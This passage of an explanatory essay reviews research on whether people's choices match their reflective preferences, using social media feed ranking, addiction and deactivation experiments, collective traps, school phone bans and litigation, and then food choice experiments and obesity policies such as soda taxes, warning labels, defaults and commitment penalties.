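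Wording also affects the results. People answer "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" differently, and former Facebook employees have said that the company chose the second question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Asking whether a post is "worth your time" sets a low bar that most posts pass. Even so, when Facebook ranked political posts by predicted answers to that question in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

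Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that survey-based ranking improves retention, though several platforms told them it can. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta have since published some in *Retentive Relevance*. They asked people straight after a video how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. The answers predicted whether people came back the next day better than likes, watch time or other survey questions did. In a 14-day experiment, using a model of these answers to adjust the ranking improved retention, engagement and measures of content quality.

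The result shows that a platform can take users' answers into account without losing users, but asking whether they plan to return reflects the company's goal more than the user's. A smoker would truthfully say that she is very likely to buy another packet. Bakhshi and colleagues did find that the answers correlated with saying a video was worth one's time (0.63), so most people who planned to return probably also valued what they saw. But higher retention could be bad for anyone who returns out of habit or because all her friends are there.

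Another option is to let people adjust the feed themselves, but on most platforms only a few per cent of users touch any control apart from following accounts. An internal Meta document from 2021 shows that such figures are a poor guide to what people want. When users had to turn on a setting that hid like counts, 0.72% did so, but when the counts were hidden by default, 35% left them that way. Neither figure measures how many people would rather not see the counts, so Meta would have to ask them.

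### Would people see only what they agree with?

If people choose their own feeds, they may choose to hear only from their own side. Milli and colleagues found some support for this worry. Their feed based on stated preferences was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It showed readers less hostility towards their own side, but about as much towards the other side.

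If anything, engagement ranking worked against echo chambers. Tweets from the other side made up 16% of the political tweets in Twitter's engagement ranking and 11% of those in the date-ordered list. Efstratiou and colleagues likewise found that date-ordered lists separated people by party more than engagement ranking did. People choose deliberately which accounts to follow, and they mostly follow their own side, so on reflection they may well still prefer politics they agree with. Agan and colleagues had earlier found the opposite for race and religion on Facebook, where ranking by stated preferences showed people fewer posts from their own group.

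But Milli and colleagues had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter had picked half of them for engagement. Polite tweets from the other side may have been rare. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, the feed greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. A platform choosing from thousands of posts would have far more room to do this.

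Seeing more posts from the other side does little good if most of them are abusive. In an article republished by Stuff, Epstein and two co-authors argue that showing people their opponents' most provocative posts may increase polarisation. They suggest promoting posts that appeal across party lines and also fit the reader's values. This kind of ranking, known as bridging, favours posts that are liked by people who usually disagree. If one post gets 100 likes from Democrats and none from Republicans, and another gets 30 from each, an engagement ranking puts the first on top because it has 100 likes in total and the second has 60. A bridging ranking that counts only the likes from whichever party liked the post less puts the second on top, with 30 to 0.

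Evidence on bridging is encouraging but mixed. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes an experiment in which bridging increased agreement between liberals and conservatives in some cases. But it also reduced moral and emotional political posts in the simulated feeds so much that people underestimated how common some of them were. Stafford's *Another algorithm is possible* describes the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which tried the idea with users of Facebook, X and Reddit. One of its rankings promoted posts with support from both parties, and another replaced political content with posts that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.

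Epstein told 404 Media that feeds where people see only their own values would be "a very scary and dark reality". He also guessed that many people care about seeing a range of views, though he said he had no data on this. If some people would choose a one-sided feed even after thinking it over, a ranking based on their values works as it should when it gives them one. The remaining objection is that their fellow citizens have an interest in how they vote and argue, which may justify showing them other views even though they don't want to see them.

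*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) offers some support for his guess. The young adults in that study distinguished the news that draws the most engagement from the news they thought an ideal feed should put first. They also judged feeds as a whole, considering the balance and variety of perspectives. Surveys about single posts, like YouTube's star ratings or the questions Milli and colleagues asked, cannot show whether people want balance. A platform could find out by letting people compare whole feeds.

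## Do people want to spend as long online as they do?

A person can like every post in her feed and still wish she had put her phone down an hour earlier. *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), describes a survey of about 2,000 American adults in which more than half said they used their smartphone too much. About 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth, while about 42% wanted no change. Such answers are easy to give, so the economists also ran an experiment to see whether people would act on them.

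### What counts as addiction

Plaintiffs and journalists often call heavy social media use an addiction, but the word can refer to an illness, a habit or a failure of self-control. The DSM-5, the manual American psychiatrists use for diagnosis, includes gambling disorder, in which people keep gambling despite harmful consequences and struggle to stop. It does not include social media addiction, and researchers disagree about how to define the term.

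Economists use the word "addiction" more broadly. Allcott and colleagues use it for the combination of habit formation and a self-control problem. An activity is habit-forming if doing more of it today makes a person do more of it later. She has a self-control problem if she does more of it than she would have chosen in advance. Neither part is an illness, and each can occur without the other. Someone who watches a chess channel every evening may be glad of the habit, and someone who stays up all night reading gossip once a year has had a lapse of self-control without forming a habit.

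Questionnaires can make addiction look almost universal. In the survey, 84% of people said they often or always did at least one thing the researchers classed as a sign of moderate addiction, and 41% reported at least one sign of severe addiction. But the most common sign was checking the phone straight after waking, which some people may have done only to turn off the alarm. Most participants felt their smartphone made their life better, and 19% felt it made their life worse.

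### An experiment on habits and self-control

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) describes the experiment in full. In spring 2020 the researchers recruited Android users through Facebook and Instagram adverts that did not mention phones or social media. Participants installed an app that recorded what was on their screen every five seconds. The figures for "social media" cover time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, so they include some ordinary browsing.

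To test for habits, they offered a randomly chosen quarter of the participants $50 for every hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. That is about $2.50 for each hour not spent on the apps. These people used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the others, a drop of 39%. Using the apps less also made people want them less, so after the payments stopped, they still used them 19 minutes a day less for three weeks and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that.

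Participants learned about the payments three weeks before they began. Becker and Murphy's rational addicts would have started cutting down at once, because a weaker habit would make the money easier to earn. Participants' early reduction was only 12% of what the economists' model predicts for people who take their habits fully into account. Yet they correctly predicted that they would still use the apps less after the payments ended. They seem to have known that the apps were habit-forming but ignored this when deciding how long to spend on them.

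To test self-control, the researchers let 60% of participants set a daily time limit for each app, starting the next day. When the time ran out, the phone closed the app. Four in five of these people then had to wait 2 to 20 minutes to get more time, or couldn't get any more at all.

Participants weren't paid to set limits on their phone use, but 78% set limits that restricted it and kept those limits into the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the limit-setting feature for three weeks. When they compared a bonus for cutting down with a fixed payment, 24% said they valued the bonus more because they wanted an incentive to use their phone less.

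This is good evidence of a real conflict, because neither a hypocrite nor a rational addict would pay for a private restriction on her own behaviour. The surveys encouraged people to set limits that matched the screen time they had called ideal, so some may have set them to please the researchers, but that is a less convincing explanation for why they kept the limits for 12 weeks. Participants were also not fully aware of the problem. Those who had neither the bonus nor the limits used the apps about six minutes a day more than they had predicted, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use.

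### From 22 minutes to 31% of use

Allcott and colleagues estimate that people would spend 31% less time on these apps if they had no self-control problems. In their model, a person deciding in advance how much to use an app considers only how much she will enjoy it and what she gives up to use it. In the moment, temptation makes her act as if each unit of use were worth more than she judged in advance. As in Becker and Murphy's model, past use also makes later use more attractive.

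The researchers assume that the time limits removed all temptation, so they treat the 22-minute reduction as temptation's direct effect on use. But using an app less today also weakens the habit, which reduces use later. The results of the bonus can be used to estimate roughly how much this adds. A cut of 56 minutes a day in one period led to cuts of 19 and 12 minutes in the next two. If the effect keeps shrinking at that rate, the later cuts add up to about 52 minutes. A direct reduction of 22 minutes in every period would then grow to about 22 × (56 + 52)/56 = 42 minutes. The full model, which also accounts for people's inattention to their habits, gives 48 minutes, or 31% of use.

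The estimate is too low if some temptation remained despite the limits, and too high if the limits also blocked use that people still wanted on reflection, for example when they had an unexpectedly free afternoon. The experiment took place early in the pandemic, when people spent more time on screens, and before short videos became so popular. The effect also varied widely among participants, with self-control problems adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

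An app can be valuable even to people who use it too much. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs each person $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. They cite estimates that a single platform benefits its American users by between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year. But economists usually get such estimates by asking what people would need to be paid to leave a platform while others stay, and that method fails in a collective trap.

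### Paying for everyone to leave

In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) tested for such a trap with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram in different circumstances. Some students could later receive a real offer based on their answers, so those who exaggerated could miss a deal they wanted.

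| Who leaves for four weeks | TikTok user, on average | Instagram user, on average |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves, and the others stay | Would need to receive $55 | Would need to receive $47 |
| She leaves, and researchers ask other students to leave too | Would need to receive $39 | Would need to receive $37 |
| All participating students at her university leave | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The $55 a month that a user would need to quit TikTok on her own mostly measures how bad it is to be left out, rather than what TikTok is worth to her. She would pay $24 for everyone on campus, including her, to quit, so being the only one without TikTok must leave her $79 worse off than if nobody there had it. Joining recovers $55 of that, but she is still $24 worse off than if nobody had it. For Instagram, being left out makes a user $53 worse off, and joining recovers $47.

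These are averages, and many students wanted to keep the apps. On this measure, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have been better off without the app on campus. But when asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users, compared with 57% of Instagram users, said they would prefer to live in a world without the platform. Perhaps some TikTok users would welcome a month's break on campus but not the end of TikTok everywhere. Either way, at least a large minority of users seem to be caught in a trap. Only 5% of the students wanted a world without a maps app, so they were not simply hostile to technology.

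Non-users wanted others to leave even more than users did, and 83% of those who did not use TikTok would have paid something for a campus-wide break from it. They may be suffering from being left out, but some may simply dislike TikTok. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users why they stayed on a platform they wished did not exist, 76% of Instagram users and 40% of TikTok users gave fear of missing out as their main reason.

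### Happier without it, but still asking for money

Even people who have enjoyed a break from social media ask for a lot of money to take another. In *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, a chapter of the *World Happiness Report*, Sunstein (2026) discusses a trial in which Allcott and others recruited 2,743 Facebook users. The median user wanted $100 to leave for four weeks. Those who left became happier, more satisfied and less anxious, but afterwards they still wanted a median of $86 to stay away for another four weeks.

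Being left out cannot fully explain this, because these people had already left while their friends stayed, and still felt better. Sunstein suggests they may have kept the original $100 in mind and adjusted it only a little, or that they had not connected their better mood with leaving Facebook. They may also have cared about things other than their mood. People who left Facebook knew less about politics, and some may accept a little more anxiety in return for news or contact with relatives. If so, their choice to return does not conflict with their values.

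The price people put on social media also depends on how researchers ask for it. In a national survey, Sunstein found that Facebook users would pay a median of $5 a month to use the site but would need $99 to give it up. He suggests that some people would not pay because they think they are wasting their time on social media, but adds that they may just be annoyed at the idea of paying for something that has always been free. Multiplying a monthly price by 12 can also overstate the benefits, according to *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025), because people who have spent a month off Facebook value later months less.

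### Do people feel better after a break?

In the largest trial, 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users deactivated their accounts before the 2020 US election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, offered 27% of them $150 to stay away for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay away for one. The six-week Facebook group scored 0.060 standard deviations higher than the one-week group on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested.

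The small effects do not mean that people gain little from less screen time, because people who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other apps, and those who left Instagram spent all of it that way. The trial also included only people willing to leave for $25 a week, which excluded anyone who valued the platforms more and perhaps some people with the strongest habits.

Cutting off most online activity on the phone had a larger effect. Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, asked 467 people to block mobile internet for two weeks. They could still call, text and use a computer. During the first two weeks, the group with the block rated their mood at 6.62 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.02 for those still waiting their turn, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. After its two-week block, each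 group also did better on a computer test of attention. People in both groups spent more time exercising, being in nature and seeing people in person.

The first group's average phone use fell from 314 minutes a day to 161, then rose to 265 in the two weeks after the block, still 49 minutes below where it started. Only 119 of the 467 kept the block on for at least 10 of the 14 days, although all had volunteered. A third of the participants dropped out of the study, and they had worse mental health to begin with. Castelo and colleagues compare the improvement in depression favourably with that from antidepressants, but their figure is the change from before the block to after it, whereas drug trials compare patients with a placebo group.

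Asking people to cut down seems to have little effect. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being*, researchers asked young adults who used social media for nearly three hours a day to keep to 30 minutes. Of the 346 people with a time limit who provided later data, only 10% kept to it for even one week. In another study, with a 60-minute limit and daily reminders, more than half didn't meet the target on any of the 21 days. The groups with limits felt no better than the others, but they had hardly changed their behaviour. In the experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, by contrast, people chose their own limits and the phone enforced them.

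Reviews that combine many small trials are more encouraging. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* pools 35 experiments with 7,160 participants and reports improvements of 0.22 standard deviations in depressive symptoms and 0.36 in well-being, though results varied a lot between studies. These effects are far larger than those in the 2025 trial, which had five times as many participants. Burnell, Meter and Andrade found a small and varied effect in their review and considered it only weak support for restricting social media. They recommend studying how particular online experiences cause harm, instead of total time online. A break of a few weeks probably helps some people without greatly improving the average person's mood.

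### Can such trials settle the argument about teenagers?

Sceptics argue that if quitting helps so little, social media cannot be the main reason American teenagers' mental health has worsened since 2012. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, replies that the trials do not test the claim about teenagers, which concerns what happens when a whole generation joins at a young age and stays for years. The trials usually ask adults who have used social media for years to quit for a few weeks while their friends stay on it.

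In the example of the school class, a pupil would lose if she left the app by herself but gain if everyone left. A trial that persuaded only one pupil to leave would therefore get even the direction of the effect wrong, so Felton recommends trials that assign whole groups to quit together.

Some evidence comes from whole communities. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) cite research showing that students' mental health got worse when Facebook spread from college to college in 2004 and 2005. But Facebook had no news feed then, so the result may not apply to today's platforms.

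Felton leaves open the possibility of large harm to teenagers but gives no evidence for it, and he accepts that economic conditions may also have damaged their mental health. Another chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026) cites a survey in which a quarter of American 13- and 14-year-olds used social media for seven or more hours a day. That is a good reason to study whether such heavy use is safe, but the number of hours does not show how much harm it does or whether the teenagers would rather spend less time online. Most trials have taken place in the United States and Western Europe. *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) describes plans for a larger international experiment.

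### Limits and pledges

Most phones and platforms offer time limits, but few people use them. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song attribute this partly to companies making them hard to find in settings menus. In their experiment, which guided people through setting limits, 89% of those who could set them did so. They suggest that governments could require companies to prompt users to set limits, or to set default limits that users can change.

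The best limit is hard to override on impulse but can be relaxed when needed. Apple's and Google's built-in tools let people override a limit immediately, when temptation is strongest. But people may abandon a limit that they cannot relax. A short delay can help if the temptation passes quickly, because a person who has to wait five minutes for more Instagram is choosing partly for her later self. The researchers randomly varied the delay, but had not published the comparison by June 2026.

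Allcott and colleagues think that teenagers may not much want limits, because they may not yet have decided how much social media is good for them. A personal limit also doesn't reduce the fear of missing out. Wait Until 8th, an American campaign, asks parents to promise not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, at about age 14. The pledge takes effect only once ten families with children in the same grade have signed, so that no child is the only one without a phone. More than 145,000 families have joined, which shows that parents want to coordinate but doesn't show whether their children are better off.

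Some of the researchers behind the TikTok study have founded a company, Nomo, that encourages groups to take breaks from social media together, so they have a commercial interest in this solution. They say it is an open question whether many people will adopt it.

### Phone bans in schools

By May 2026, at least 37 American states and Washington, D.C., had restricted pupils' phone use in schools, and 31 of these laws dated from 2025 or 2026. Louisiana bans pupils from having phones at any time during the school day, while California and New York require school districts to write their own rules. A pupil who puts her phone away misses little if her classmates have to do the same.

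The evidence for these laws is better than for most social media policies. Allcott and colleagues cite four recent studies as evidence that school restrictions can improve pupils' well-being, academic results or both. The bans were not randomly assigned, so other differences between schools could explain part of the improvement. Many of the laws are also too new for researchers to know their long-term effects. A ban could help pupils learn even if they caught up on their phones in the evening and used them just as much in total, so better grades alone would not show that it had reduced compulsive use.

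### Australia's minimum age

In 2024 Australia passed a law that bars children under 16 from having accounts on major social media platforms. The law could let a whole class leave together, when any pupil who left alone would be left out. But the result depends on how many children obey. If most of them get round the age check, a child who follows the law will be left out and may be worse off than before.

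Allcott and colleagues report no measured effects of the law in their June 2026 brief. They warn that the law may push children towards less regulated sites, and that some children would lose contact with people like themselves who live far away. They conclude that "it is unclear whether zero use is better than unregulated use". Counting closed accounts would show only whether platforms had complied. To find out whether the law works, researchers would have to measure children's total time online, sleep and well-being, and ask them whether they were glad that their friends had left too.

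### Rules on addictive design

Lawmakers can also restrict particular features while leaving people free to use the platforms. The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires large platforms to offer a feed not based on profiling the user. In 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke this law. A New York law passed in 2024 prohibits platforms from showing algorithmic feeds to under-18s without a parent's consent.

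Such rules would probably reduce the time people spend on social media, as the switch to chronological feeds did on Facebook and Instagram. But people may spend less time on a feed simply because it is worse. Allcott and colleagues would call a feature addictive only if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it. Researchers could test autoplay by asking people on Sunday whether they want it for the coming week. Few such studies exist, so regulators cannot yet say with confidence which features to ban.

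Bursztyn and colleagues point to features that disadvantage people without an account. TikTok hides comments from them, for example, and X hides full threads. A company can win users this way without making its product better. Restricting such features would take little away from existing users, but the researchers have not tested whether it would free anyone from the trap.

They also consider a tax on social media use, which could help non-users by reducing the pressure to join but would make the platforms more expensive and less lively for the people who stay. By their figures, a tax high enough to drive every student in the experiment off the platforms would leave students better off on average. They still think shutting down the market would probably be a mistake, because many users value the platforms.

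### The case against Meta and Google

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found in *K.G.M. v. Meta et al.* that Meta and Google had been negligent in designing their platforms, and awarded $6 million in damages. It was the first social media addiction case to go to trial, and thousands more were pending. The jury decided one person's claim, so we can't infer from the verdict how many users have been harmed or which features should change.

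Companies of this size can easily afford $6 million, but a thousand similar awards would cost $6 billion. That could give them a reason to remove features that users would rather not have. It could equally lead them to add warnings and parental controls that help in court but that few people use. Researchers would need access to the companies' data on how users' behaviour changes to tell which had happened.

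## Why do people eat in ways they regret, and what changes it?

People who regret how they eat can't give up food the way they could delete TikTok, so they have to decide several times a day what to eat and when to stop. For many people, these decisions lead to obesity, which doctors usually define as a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of 30 or more. The World Health Organization estimated that about 890 million adults, roughly one in six, were obese in 2022.

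The American rate is far higher, though in Gallup's surveys it fell from a record 39.9% of adults in 2022 to 36.4% in 2026, according to The News International's *GLP-1 drugs cut US obesity from 39.9% to 36.4%* (2026). Respondents report their own height and weight, and many understate their weight, so the true figures are probably higher. When government researchers weighed and measured a sample of Americans between 2021 and 2023, 40.3% of the adults were obese.

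### Choosing a meal and choosing a weight

People who are obese chose their food one meal at a time, and a single meal has almost no effect on anyone's weight. Their food purchases therefore don't show that they prefer being obese to eating less, although an economist who relies on revealed preference might conclude that they do.

Suppose a woman starts buying a 240-calorie muffin on her way to work. One muffin adds at most about 30 grams of fat. If she eats an extra one every day, she will eventually gain about 10 kg, half of it in the first year, according to a rule of thumb that the obesity researcher Kevin Hall and his colleagues published in 2011.

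Suppose a woman buys a muffin from a bakery every day, and each one gives her one unit of pleasure, or 365 over a year. Suppose also that the weight she gains does 500 units of harm to her health and comfort. Each muffin's share of that harm is about 1.4 units, which is more than the pleasure, but the 30 grams it adds don't show on the scales, so she ignores them. After 365 choices that all looked harmless, she is 135 units worse off. If the same weight gain did only 300 units of harm, the muffins would leave her 65 units better off, and the bakery's sales would be the same.

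Some economists think the second case is common. Primrose (2024), in *A Lopsided Reflation*, describes their argument that people weigh the pleasure of eating against their future health, and that some rationally decide being thinner isn't worth what they would have to give up. On this view, they are obese by choice and the government has no reason to intervene. The argument is coherent, but it assumes people have the kind of foresight that Becker and Murphy attributed to addicts, and food purchases alone cannot confirm that they do.

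The philosopher C. Tyler DesRoches proposes judging whole patterns of eating instead of single choices. His example in *Which Option is Best for Me* is Emmett, who can afford either a slice of cake or a piece of fruit. Emmett cares about his health, approves of caring about it when he reflects, and deeply regrets his sugar binges. On this view, what matters is whether his choices add up to a healthy diet over time, so he can still have cake at his best friend's wedding. DesRoches applies this only to people who admit to a self-control problem, so it gives no reason to correct someone who has thought about his health and still prefers the cake.

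### Why people began to eat more

In *Food in Popular Literature*, Ferrier (2014) reviewed three popular books with very different politics and found that they gave much the same account. As more women took jobs, households cooked less and bought more prepared food. Companies had designed this food to be tasty, convenient and cheap, and people often ate too much of it. The books differ on which part of this, if any, was a mistake.

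Many economists emphasise falling food prices and inventions such as the microwave, which reduced the time it takes to prepare a meal. A family that gains an hour every evening and a few kilos over the years may be better off overall. But speed also has a drawback for someone with present bias. She can now have chips within minutes of wanting them, whereas she had to decide an hour ahead when they took that long to peel, cut and fry.

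Others blame the products. The journalist Michael Moss describes how food companies look for the "bliss point", the amount of sugar that tasters like best. The economist Jayson Lusk sees nothing wrong with companies making food that people enjoy. Moss suggests such products are addictive by design, but Ferrier notes that Moss uses "addictive" for several things, including habit, weak self-control and not knowing the right portion size. A label could help people who don't know the right portion size, but it would do little to change a habit.

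Money and time also limit what people can choose. In *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) priced the ingredients for two diets at a large American supermarket chain. At 2,000 calories a day, a week of unprocessed meals cost $151, while a week of ultra-processed meals, which consist mostly of industrial ingredients and additives, cost $106. Primrose complains that economists reduce a social problem to individual choice, whether they attribute obesity to rational decisions or to mental shortcuts and biases. This is a fair criticism of any account that assumes a parent prefers a food when she bought it because it was the cheapest she could find after work.

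Biology helps explain who gains weight. Hall told Liebman of the magazine *Nutrition Action* that genes account for 40% to 70% of the differences in body size between people in a given environment. Genes have not changed enough in 50 years to explain the rise in obesity, but they make some people more likely to gain weight when food is plentiful. People also get hungrier and burn fewer calories as they lose weight. Contestants on the American television show *The Biggest Loser* lost an average of 130 pounds (59 kg) in 30 weeks, but six years later they had regained about two-thirds of it. A person's weight is therefore poor evidence of how much she cares about her health or how hard she has tried to lose it.

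### Food chosen a week ahead

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered 200 workers in Amsterdam a free snack to be delivered a week later. Ninety-nine chose an apple or a banana, and 101 chose chocolate, crisps or nuts. When the researchers came back, they let everyone choose again. About 70 of the 99 switched from fruit to an unhealthy snack, but only about five of the 101 switched to fruit, a difference too one-sided to be explained by random changes of mind.

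Some participants made their first choice straight after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most were hungry. Among those due to receive their snack in the late afternoon, 44% chose fruit if they had just eaten lunch, but only 22% did if they were hungry when choosing. Advance choices are therefore not always calm judgements about what is best. But failing to foresee hunger cannot explain all the reversals, because most people who first chose fruit switched even when they made both choices at the same time of day.

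The size of the effect varies. Live Science's *Snacks Overpower Our Best Intentions* describes another Dutch study, with 585 participants, in which only 27% of those who had planned to eat a healthy snack switched to an unhealthy one, while more than 90% of those who had chosen an unhealthy snack kept to it.

Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, ran a similar experiment with groceries in poor neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles. The 389 shoppers, who did not know they were in an experiment, each ordered a free $10 basket from a list of ten fruits and vegetables and ten sweet or salty snacks. On delivery a week later, they could exchange up to four items for others on the list. In the weeks before the researchers offered them a way to rule out exchanges, 46% of the shoppers made at least one. Of the exchanges that changed the balance between the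 two kinds of food, 86% reduced the share of fruit and vegetables.

The changes were small on average, adding 62 calories to a basket of about 2,700 in Chicago. The first orders there contained slightly more fruit and vegetables than snacks (5.4 items out of ten), which supports part of Primrose's complaint. When food and home delivery were free, people in a poor neighbourhood ordered plenty of vegetables, so their usual diet may partly reflect what they can afford and reach. But money and distance cannot explain why some of them gave up those vegetables when the food arrived.

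Before a later delivery, the researchers asked shoppers whether they wanted to be able to make exchanges again or be bound by their order. At least once, 53% chose to be bound, including 44% of those who had made exchanges and 60% of those who had not. Offering the restriction therefore had no measurable effect on what people ended up with. Sadoff and colleagues think that the people with the largest self-control problems may be the least aware of them. But some people may have exchanged carrots for biscuits, been pleased with the biscuits and wanted to be able to make exchanges again.

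The researchers adapted Bernheim and Rangel's approach to judge whether the exchanges made people worse off. They set aside the foods a shopper had exchanged and estimated her tastes from the rest. If she chose apples both times and never chose crisps, they would infer that she values fruit and vegetables more than snacks, and would count an exchange of carrots for biscuits as a loss. By this measure, half of those who made exchanges ended up with a worse basket. The result depends on the assumption that someone who likes apples also likes carrots.

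The researchers also estimated that making all shoppers keep to their advance orders would leave about 15% of them worse off judged by their advance preferences, and about 30% judged by their preferences on delivery. Applying the rule only to those whom the model identifies as harmed by exchanges would leave at most 7% worse off. But to do this, a government would need a detailed record of each person's food choices, which many people would find more intrusive than a tax.

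### Eating more without enjoying it more

In the trial by Hall and colleagues, 20 adults lived in a research clinic for four weeks and ate an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and an unprocessed one for two, in random order. The researchers served them twice as much food as they needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked. The two diets offered the same number of calories and similar amounts of carbohydrate, fat and fibre. People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kg, whereas they lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed diet. They did not rate the ultra-processed meals as significantly more pleasant.

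This looks like the example of the party guest with the potato chips, but the participants rated only the food and their appetite, and nobody asked whether they wished they had stopped sooner.

Processing itself may not be the cause. *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* notes that the two diets consisted of very different foods, such as ravioli and baked cod. Excluding drinks, the ultra-processed food also had nearly twice as many calories per gram, and people ate it faster. Hall told Liebman about interim results from the first half of the participants in a second trial. They ate about 1,000 more calories a day on an ultra-processed diet that was high in calories per gram and in combinations such as fat with sugar, but did not overeat on one that was low in both. *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* compares two diets that were each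 about 95% ultra-processed and reports that eating speed affected how much people ate throughout the two weeks. If these findings hold up, companies could reduce overeating by changing their recipes, without anyone having to give up packaged food.

Trials with people living at home have had mixed results. *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake* describes one in which 43 men did not eat significantly more calories on the ultra-processed diet, though the researchers had no objective check on what they ate. *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025) reports the UPDATE trial, which provided 55 overweight or obese adults in England with eight weeks of each diet. Both followed official British advice on healthy eating. Participants lost 2.06% of their weight on the minimally processed diet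 and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one.

Participants found their cravings easier to control on the minimally processed diet, but they rated its flavours lower and were less satisfied with its delivery and preparation. Twelve people dropped out, ten of them while on this diet and none while on the other. So even when the food was free, eating the healthier diet meant less enjoyable meals and more effort. Someone who knows about the extra weight loss and still prefers the ready meals may be making a reasonable choice.

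### Taxes, labels, defaults and penalties

Researchers have usually measured how policies affect what people buy, and less often what they eat or weigh. Buying less of one product may have no effect on weight if people replace it with another.

In January 2017 Philadelphia began taxing sweetened drinks at 1.5 cents an ounce. Christina Roberto and colleagues (2019) found that sales of taxed drinks at large shops fell by 51%, or by 38% after allowing for extra purchases just outside the city. John Cawley and colleagues (2019) found that adults in Philadelphia drank soda less often, but detected no average change among children. In Seattle, which introduced a similar tax in 2018, Jessica Jones-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a small fall in children's body mass index compared with children in nearby areas.

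Britain's 2018 soft drinks levy depends on a drink's sugar content, so companies could avoid it by using less sugar. Many did, which reduced the sugar in people's drinks even if they kept buying the same brand. Nina Rogers and colleagues (2023) found that obesity among girls aged 10 and 11 was 8% lower than expected from earlier trends, but found no such difference among boys.

Lusk objects that these taxes hit the poor hardest and that most of the costs of obesity fall on the obese person. "When did my weight become someone else's problem?" he asks, in a passage Ferrier quotes. This is a strong objection to taxing people for the harm they do to others. In *Regressive Sin Taxes* (2019), the economists Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky defended a soda tax on different grounds. They asked Americans about nutrition and whether they drank more soda than they should, and estimated from the answers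 that people would drink about a third less if they knew as much as a dietitian and had no self-control problems. So a tax can make some drinkers better off by their own standards, and poorer people may gain the most because they drink more soda. But the tax also charges people who know the risks and are happy with how much they drink.

Warning labels leave shoppers free to buy a product at the same price. Since 2016, Chile has required black warning labels on packaged foods high in sugar, salt, saturated fat or calories, and has restricted their marketing to children. Lindsey Smith Taillie and colleagues (2021) estimated that households bought 24% fewer calories from foods that qualified for a label. Total calories purchased fell by only about 3.5%, because households bought more of other foods.

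Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023) found that the labelled products Chileans stopped buying were mostly ones they had wrongly believed to be healthy. A label changes little for a shopper who already knows that chocolate contains sugar. Many companies also changed their recipes to get just under the limits for requiring a label. The effect on weight is hard to estimate because the labelling law covered the whole country at once, leaving no comparable group of Chileans without labels.

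Defaults don't require people to learn anything or pay more. When Walt Disney World began serving fruit or vegetables and a healthier drink with children's meals unless families asked for something else, 48% of families kept the side dish and 66% kept the drink, according to John Peters and colleagues (2016). Calories from the side dishes and drinks sold with these meals fell by 21%. But keeping a default is weak evidence of what parents value, since many presumably kept the fries when those were the default.

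Penalties provide better evidence if people volunteer for them. Janet Schwartz and colleagues (2014) studied South African households that already got 25% off healthy groceries. They offered to withhold a month's discount from any household that did not raise the healthy share of its shopping by five percentage points. 36% of households accepted, although they could only lose money by doing so. These households raised the healthy share by an average of 3.5 percentage points over six months, while households that declined did not change. In a trial by Kevin Volpp and colleagues (2008), people who risked losing their own money if they missed weight-loss targets lost 6.4 kg in 16 weeks, compared with 1.8 kg in the control group. The researchers matched their deposits, which was part of the appeal. Three months after the payments ended, the groups' weight loss no longer differed significantly.

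| Correction | What people bought or ordered | What people ate or drank | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| City drinks taxes | 38% fewer taxed drinks (Philadelphia) | Adults drank soda less often; no clear average change among children (Philadelphia) | Small fall in children's body mass index (Seattle) |
| Chile's labels and marketing limits | 24% fewer calories from high-sugar and similar foods; about 3.5% fewer overall | Not measured in these studies | No comparison group |
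| Ordering a week ahead | About 2% fewer calories per basket (Chicago) | Not measured directly | Not measured |
| Healthy default | 21% fewer calories in children's sides and drinks | Not measured | Not measured |
| Discount at risk | Healthy share up 3.5 percentage points | Not measured | Not measured |
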